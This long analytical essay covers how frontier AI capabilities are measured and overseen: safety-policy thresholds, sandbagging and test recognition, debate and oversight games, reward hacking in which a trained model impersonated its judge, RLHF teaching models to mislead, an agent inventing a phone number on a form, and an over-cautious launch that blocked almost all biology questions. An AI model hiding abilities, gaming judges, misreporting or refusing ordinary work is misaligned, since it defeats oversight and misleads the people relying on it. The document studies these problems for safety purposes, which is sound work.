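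Publications record what researchers did, so they are stronger evidence than a six-minute rating. But they also reflect what researchers could get funded and what their colleagues were already doing. A good proposal that the whole field had overlooked would match no published work and score badly, just like a foolish one. The benchmark also measures how varied the proposals are, but variety doesn't show which unusual proposals are good. The results show that models choose research differently from people, but not how much of the difference is due to bad judgment.

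Training on expert preferences could make the problem worse. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' ratings, some models improved, but their explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could raise its score by learning the tastes of ten people without getting better at recognising good research.

The most convincing check would be to carry out the proposals and examine the results. Baig and colleagues modelled their proposals on human-written ones, each meant to take one or two researchers four months, with a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month. At that scale, the benchmark's 50 proposals would require 17 to 33 person-years of work and up to $3 million of computing. People would still have to judge which findings mattered.

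### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Laboratory skill is a standard example of tacit knowledge, because scientists learn much of it by working beside others. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to test some of this knowledge in writing. Its 322 difficult questions cover problems that arise in practice and were selected so that the answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialities.

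Hong and colleagues then tested whether AI helps people in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

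The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with experts on well-posed questions, whereas the trial compares novices who have AI with novices who don't. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, understand the advice and carry it out by hand. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed and described the problem. The question can be about tacit knowledge, but the model needs only the part the expert could put into words. Results on the test therefore overstate what a beginner can do with a model's help.

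The trial could also have missed a real benefit. The percentages correspond to four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect even if AI had doubled a novice's chance of finishing. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either.

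The models are also more than a year old. Newer ones may ask better questions when a novice gives a vague description, or interpret photographs of a failed attempt more reliably. They might equally give better advice that beginners still can't carry out. Neither the 2025 trial nor scores on a written test can show which of these is true of current models.

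## What happens to safety thresholds when a dangerous ability has no adequate test?

A laboratory trial of how much an AI model helps people takes months, and developers can't wait that long to decide how much protection a new model needs. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Testers check for that ability before release. If they find signs of it, or can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against model theft.

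Anthropic introduced its policy of this kind in 2023. The company promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Such policies later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

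The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds of these specialists.

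The third threshold applies to AI systems with enough access and responsibility that they could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which test results would cross a threshold. The company says it can't yet specify these in advance, and asks instead for strong arguments that a system is safe. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't.

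### Which dangers have a threshold

Developers agree that biological weapons need a threshold, but they disagree about persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered persuasion from 2023, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" on it, higher than in any other category. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The revised framework requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

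Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks.

| Policy | Persuasion or manipulation | Autonomy | Biology |
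|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removed | Tracks AI self-improvement; studies long-range autonomy without a threshold | Two thresholds, "high" and "critical" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Thresholds for AI research; also covers models that might undermine human control | Threshold for help with weapons |
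| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Named systemic risk | Loss of control is a named systemic risk | Named systemic risk |

OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, so an ability can go untracked because nobody knows how to test it. Persuasion is not the clearest example, since researchers can measure its short-term effects. Its likely harms also build up gradually, so it fits poorly with OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. Rules against covert campaigns can work regardless of how a model scores on a persuasion test.

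Without a threshold, no test result obliges a developer to act. When AI systems beat elite debaters at changing opinions in 2026, they crossed no threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy or OpenAI's 2025 framework, because neither had one for persuasion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, does include a related test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's scaling policy attaches no safeguard to that score.

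### The ruling-out argument

A developer who concludes that a model is below a threshold usually relies on a ruling-out argument, which has three premises:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would pass the test.
2. The testers brought out the best the model can do.
3. The model did not pass.

If all three are true, the model lacks the ability. In its policy, Anthropic expects developers to argue this way about sabotage at first, with a simple case that relies heavily on their models' limited abilities.

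The first premise is false if the test requires something that the dangerous act doesn't. For example, the program trained to beat KataGo would have failed a test of general strength at Go. Similarly, a model might be unimpressive in a short debate but strongly influence someone who has come to trust it. If an ability has no test, the argument can't be made.

The second premise concerns elicitation. Testers who gave Claude Opus 4.6 an ARC-AGI-3 game without a harness, for example, could have concluded that it lacked an ability it had. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its published history of the policy that some of its early safety evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Models can also look incapable because they refuse to answer,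 so testers sometimes use versions with less safety training.

Removing refusals doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They use "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two related limitations of its analysis: models may be better at covert action, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

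Some dangerous abilities are harder to test for than others. Testers can check what a model would reveal to a novice seeking a weapon by making the same requests the novice would. Sabotage is harder to test for because a misaligned model would have reason to hide the ability. Poor performance on a sabotage test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since a model concealing it may produce the same result.

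The third premise, that the model did not pass the test, can fail in two ways. The model may pass, and then the developer needs a harder test or another argument. Or nobody may have decided beforehand what counts as passing, so someone has to judge whether the model passed after seeing the results.

Some arithmetic shows how much a failed test should reassure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test with probability s, and a model without it never passes. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

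0.2(1 − s) / (0.2(1 − s) + 0.8)

If a test has a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous ability (s = 0.95), passing it lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to about 1%. But suppose there is a 70% chance that the test covers the way this model would do harm and, independently, a 70% chance that the testers got the model to perform at its best. Then s is 0.49, and the chance falls only to 11%. Without a test it stays at 20%, a figure that could be much too high or too low.

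### What public benchmarks cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much common benchmarks cover the dangers listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They took 13 abilities from the Code, such as offensive cyber skills, and 9 behavioural tendencies, such as making things up. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with any of these abilities or tendencies that the question tested. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

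The Code doesn't explain which abilities and tendencies contribute to which systemic risk, so the researchers made that link themselves.

| Systemic risk | Share of questions counted as relevant | Questions that test the central dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% | 17 |
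| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

Almost all the questions counted under manipulation test factual accuracy or social bias, which makes manipulation appear to be by far the best-covered risk. A wrong answer to an exam question counts as a made-up fact, and made-up facts count towards manipulation. The 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion or deception are about 0.3% of the total. Prandi and colleagues found the same problem with loss of control, where most of the relevant questions test whether a model knows ethical theories, not whether it acts on them.

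The study covers only six benchmarks: *Humanity's Last Exam* and five that are general or focused on bias and truthfulness. Its review of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but these were not among the six. The figures therefore support the researchers' conclusion that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance with EU rules, but they don't show that developers leave these dangers untested.

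Biology and cyber abilities are among the most heavily tested because they are dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test alone has about 19 times as many questions as the six benchmarks have on all weapons of mass destruction. Cyber abilities are also easier to measure because a program can often check whether an attack worked. The worst gaps in testing are in abilities that take months to show, that depend on relationships with people, or that a model has a reason to hide.

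### When models pass the tests

A benchmark can help rule out a dangerous ability only if models fail enough of it to set an upper limit on what they can do, so even heavy testing stops helping once models pass. For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out 40 hours. If a dangerous project required a 40-hour horizon, the estimate could not show that the model fell short.

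Anthropic faced this problem when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do such a job, and they said it could not. They may well have been right, but outsiders had to trust the opinions of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

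Anthropic's July policy no longer includes the entry-level threshold. A model crosses the policy's research threshold if it can replace the whole research staff or double the pace of progress. Anthropic says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. For now, a model could automate a large share of junior research without crossing the threshold.

Harder tests could restore the upper limit, but they are expensive. The science benchmark GPQA cost on the order of $100,000. If METR had two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, the human baseline alone would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $300 an hour, that is nearly $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

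Such a test might not stay useful for long. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, a task ten times too long for today's best model will be within its successor's reach in a year, and the designers may need much of that year to build the test. It is plausible that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out a dangerous ability in the leading models. Building such tests is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where designers can choose harder targets and use a program to check the results.

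High scores on every affordable test don't prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's o3 outscored virologists on written questions, but novices using AI models gained no clear benefit in the laboratory. When tests neither confirm nor rule out an ability, someone has to decide whether to risk unnecessary safeguards or inadequate ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

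Caution also restricts legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. This allowed the company to release the model for other uses, but the model would also have refused a biology student's harmless question. A comparable precaution for persuasion would be much harder to design, since advertising, teaching and therapy all involve changing people's minds.

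### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic's latest decision about biology depended on all three premises. In November 2026 it released one new model in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

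That judgment had been getting harder for several releases. Anthropic described it as much less clear for Mythos 5 than before, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold because it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

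The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

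Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated small variations on existing work. The evidence for these failures of tacit judgment comes from expert graders.

The results support the verdict, though each premise has a weak point. Bacteriophages and rare earths are stand-ins for weapons work, so a model might do better or worse on actual weapons tasks. The teams also reported serious operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. If so, the exercise did not show the best the model can do. No published score would have counted as crossing CB-2.

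Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but he objects to the method. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he doubts that exercises like this one will reveal the change in advance. He also wants Anthropic to explain what kind of higher number would have changed its decision.

He is right that the missing pass mark makes the verdict hard to check, but a badly chosen one could be worse. The estimate of working days saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but a model could save a hundred days of reading without being able to replace a specialist. A feasibility score is closer to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic could state in advance what score would settle the matter, and still explain any decision to depart from it.

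Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling in the pace at which AI abilities improve. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in pace differs from a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. METR's estimate and the threshold may therefore refer to different quantities, and whether stronger safeguards apply could depend on how the speedup is defined.

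### Does a missing ability make a system safer?

If Mythos 5.2 can't tell a promising idea from a useless one, that weakness may prevent it from doing harm whatever its other strengths. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that a jagged system may need people to make up for its weaknesses when carrying out a complex plan, so it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an evenly capable one. They add that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on a single skill.

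Suppose a harmful project needs three abilities, and a model succeeds at the first two 90% of the time and at the third 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the project succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, of the time. The model's weakness at the third ability provides most of this protection. If a person supplies that ability instead and succeeds 90% of the time, the project succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time.

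The weakness therefore protects against a model acting alone much better than against people who misuse it. Even a model acting alone might hire or persuade someone to do what it can't, or it might try again after failing. If failures went unnoticed and attempts were independent, ten attempts with an 8% chance of success each would give about a 57% chance of at least one success. In practice, failures often share a cause, which would make repetition less useful, and an attempt at sabotage may alert someone.

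The same arithmetic shows why a danger could appear suddenly. If the first two abilities improved from 90% to 100%, benchmarks would record the progress, but the project's chance of success would rise only from 8% to 10%. If the third improved from 10% to 90% instead, the chance would rise to 73%. Without a test for the third ability, the published scores would not explain that jump, and nobody would know the ability's starting level. It might already be 50% rather than 10%, which would put the project's chance of success at about 40%.

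Morris and colleagues suggest watching a model's general minimum level of ability as well as its peaks, because a rising minimum makes dangerous combinations of abilities more likely. This would help with weaknesses that testers know about. They also note that a great strength combined with poor awareness of context could cause accidents, so a weakness can increase some risks and reduce others.

Whether a model meets Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold depends more on which skills its users lack than on the model's overall weaknesses. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which can already do most of the work and lacks only a rare specialist. A model that could do the specialist's part would meet the threshold, even if it failed at everything else.

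## Can people supervise an AI system whose strengths they have not measured?

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability may still hope to catch the system when it does something wrong. That requires someone to check the system's work, which gets harder once the work is better or more complicated than anything the checker could produce. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people, or weaker AI models that people trust, can supervise a stronger system.

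One well-known proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so the judge can recognise a correct answer they could not have found themselves. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions.

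In experiments, researchers choose how large a disadvantage the supervisor has relative to the AI system it supervises. They may let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see, or pick a judge with lower benchmark scores. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, selected AI judges that ranked below the debaters on public leaderboards, a measure they acknowledge is limited. Outside experiments, nobody sets the gap, and leaderboards show it only for abilities that someone has tested.

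### Four oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often oversight succeeds for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. They then applied the chess rating formula to the results, which gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role.

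They then compared these ratings with general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is able enough to play at all. It then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. On the rising part,

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

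Here g is general ability, g₁ is the minimum general ability the game requires, E₁ is the skill of a system at or below that minimum, and α is how much skill each extra point of general ability adds. The overseer and its opponent each have their own line relating general ability to skill in the game, so a lead in general ability that decides one game can make no difference in another.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger in general ability |
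|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. Stronger evidence for debate is that judges improved with general ability while debaters became no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the attackers' skill rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' skill hardly rose. The attackers improved because more capable models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

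The percentages are rough. The models misbehaved only because their instructions told them to, and people would easily have spotted many of the backdoors. The estimates also place every model exactly on the fitted line, whereas a model with uneven abilities could be far above or below it at the one skill a game requires.

### Misjudging the gap

By the same chess formula, a supervisor's chance of winning against a system that is D points stronger at the skill that decides the case is

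1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Suppose a company believes that its supervisor is 100 points weaker than the system. By the formula, the company expects to stop 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or 36%, of harmful attempts, and it plans other safeguards around that figure. But the 100 points came from general benchmarks, and the outcome depends on how well the system can hide a false assumption in a long financial forecast, which nobody has tested. If the system is 400 points stronger than the supervisor at that, the supervisor stops only 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of attempts. If the system is 100 points weaker, the supervisor stops 64%, and the company may be paying for safeguards it doesn't need.

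Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't help much. Suppose the system is equally likely to be 400 points stronger or 200 points weaker than the supervisor, an average of 100 points stronger. The supervisor then wins either 9% or 76% of the time. Since the company supervises the same system every day, whichever rate it gets is permanent.

Some developers hope to supervise a much stronger model in small steps, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps depends on the ability gap between the first model and the last, and on which side the oversight game favours. Suppose the gap is 400 points and each point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point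 steps lowers the chance of success to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the chance of success is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 37% with eight. A developer who doesn't know the gap or the overseer's advantage can't tell how many steps to use.

### Convincing wrong answers

Developers already rely heavily on people's judgment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to train a reward model that scores an AI system's answers. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, training rewards the system for being convincing even when it is wrong.

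Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to check the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. After the training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were correct hardly more often. On the story questions, one version of the training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

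A later check of the code weakens this result considerably. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the automatic rater never saw the stories, and that the model being trained usually saw too little of a story to answer. When the critics corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle teach a model to mislead.

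The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about raters who can't see what would settle the question. Such raters can reward only how an argument sounds. When a system is far ahead of its supervisor at some untested skill, the supervisor may be in the same position without knowing it.

### When a persuasive model has an opponent

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), persuasive models made judges more accurate. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read, while the models arguing could read and quote the stories.

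| Judge | No help | One adviser, assigned the right or wrong answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers had them draft several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when two equally persuasive models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised them. Wen and colleagues' models had also argued alone, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

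The lone advisers may have had an unusually gullible judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael points out that the AI judge believed them about 90% of the time, but he adds that the finding about debate held up in a later study with a better-calibrated judge. A more serious limit is that the judges' only disadvantage was not having the text. Software confirmed which quotations were genuine, so a debater could often expose a false claim by quoting the right sentence. Quotations wouldn't help someone who has read every page of a proof and still can't follow it.

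*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for a true claim rather than a false one gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, so truth also seems to be a weaker safeguard when an AI argues against it. People who were already confident of the truth resisted false arguments better, but those with little confidence found true and false claims equally persuasive. Supervisors are most likely to lack confidence on questions that a system can answer better than they can.

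### Debate with newer models

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hiding any information from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and members of the public judged the debates. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy in choosing between two answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than four times in ten. A single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

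Weaker AI models made less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and a small open model's fell from 72% to 48%. Whether debate helps therefore depends on the judge, and a developer who replaced human judges with an AI model to save money could get worse verdicts than without debate.

Judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who judged AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick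 swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. However, training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about the gap in ability. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, but the difference in problem-solving ability did not predict which pairings benefited. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 74% of the programming problems and the judge 65%, and the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 14 points. In another, the gap was wider (65% and 52%), and the critic made no difference.

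The outcome depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. That is sensible for programming, but the test requires problems with known answers, so supervisors can't use it for the judgments where they most need help.

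The supervisor's own skill is another unknown. *EduPanel* (2026) studied experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, where some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Even when they noticed a problem, they seldom changed their own ratings. A company could therefore measure its AI system well and still overestimate how many errors its expert reviewers would catch.

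### Training against a weaker judge

Supervision gets harder when a model trains on a judge's verdicts, because over many attempts training can reinforce answers that the judge wrongly approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 30% of the way through training it did so in around 90% of its answers. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

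The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

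The researchers could see the accuracy fall only because mathematics problems have answer keys. With business strategy or legal advice, a developer would see the rewards rise and might conclude that training was going well. The right set-up also depended on how strong the judge was. When the researchers weakened the judge further, a critic alone no longer kept it as reliable, and they had to let the first model reply.

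More debate isn't always better, though. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce many solutions and selected those that a weaker judge liked best. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 problems, but they suggest that no fixed number of rounds suits every task.

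### Designs that need less knowledge of the gap

Theorists have designed debates with provable guarantees. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect only a small part of the transcript, since the debaters find the disputed point. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), another design ensures that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The judge can be much less able than either debater.

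The guarantees rest on other assumptions instead of knowledge of the gap. The judge must be reliable on the small questions that a problem breaks into, and the breakdown must be stable, which roughly means that slight errors on those questions can't overturn the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for problems of this kind and proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do better. Checking a long calculation may meet these conditions, but deciding whether to trust a business partner probably doesn't, because one small doubt can change the verdict.

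Another option is to use a supervisor that makes different mistakes from the system, whether or not it is stronger. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU's exam questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, stronger models did better. This approach may become less useful, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve.

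Proofs and measured outcomes can reveal superhuman ability, and they also depend least on the gap between the system's ability and its supervisors', because a proof checker or a stopwatch works the same way however far ahead the system is. Anthropic chose tasks partly for this reason when it used Claude Opus 4.8 to automate research on fixing faults in other models. A benchmark measures whether each fix works, so the model can't succeed by persuading a person.

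Such a check covers only what someone thought to specify. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, and incorrect programs passed them. A mathematics model can also reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, and a benchmark for fixing faults may not measure the fault itself. Outcomes are no use for supervision if they become known only after the harm is done, as they would if a model gave bad advice about a merger or helped design its own successor.

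Much important work can't be put into a form that a program can check. An AI system could prove that payroll software meets its specification, but someone would still have to judge whether the specified pay matches employees' contracts. If the same system wrote the specification and explained it to the payroll manager, that judgment would depend on how well the manager could spot a mistake that sounded convincing.

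## What evidence can be had where benchmarks give none?

People can learn about an AI system's abilities by watching it do real work, which requires no answer key. They can give it one long job and study every step, compare people who work with different models, examine a developer's internal records, or investigate cases where a system did something nobody intended. These methods are harder to repeat than a benchmark, but they can reveal abilities that benchmarks miss, including some that demand ratings can't predict because they are too different from anything in a written test.

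| Evidence | What it can show | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world evaluation | That a system can finish a long, real task | Up to tens of thousands of dollars a run, plus expert reading | One success says little about reliability |
| Trial with people | How much a model changes people's work | Many hours of skilled work | People who dislike the conditions stay away |
| Inside access | How unreleased models and internal research are progressing | Months of expert time, and the developer's consent | Readers may be unable to check the evidence |
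| Incidents | What a system did when nobody had planned to test it | Little to collect, but any harm has already happened | Nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed |

### One long task, watched closely

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend open-world evaluations, in which an AI agent attempts one or a few long tasks in a real setting and people read the record of what it did. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, but they must record when and why they stepped in.

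The researchers argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, so scores can be higher than an agent's performance on vaguer, real tasks would justify. But an agent that could do the job may also score poorly because it gets stuck on a CAPTCHA or runs out of budget. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. Spending that much on each task would be impractical for a benchmark with hundreds of them.

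In their own first case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review process it didn't control. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

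People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

The logs also recorded behaviour that would not show up in a pass mark. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of requesting it. Later, without prompting, it reorganised how it checked Apple's queue, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple's reviewers approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing, so publication is a weak test of quality.

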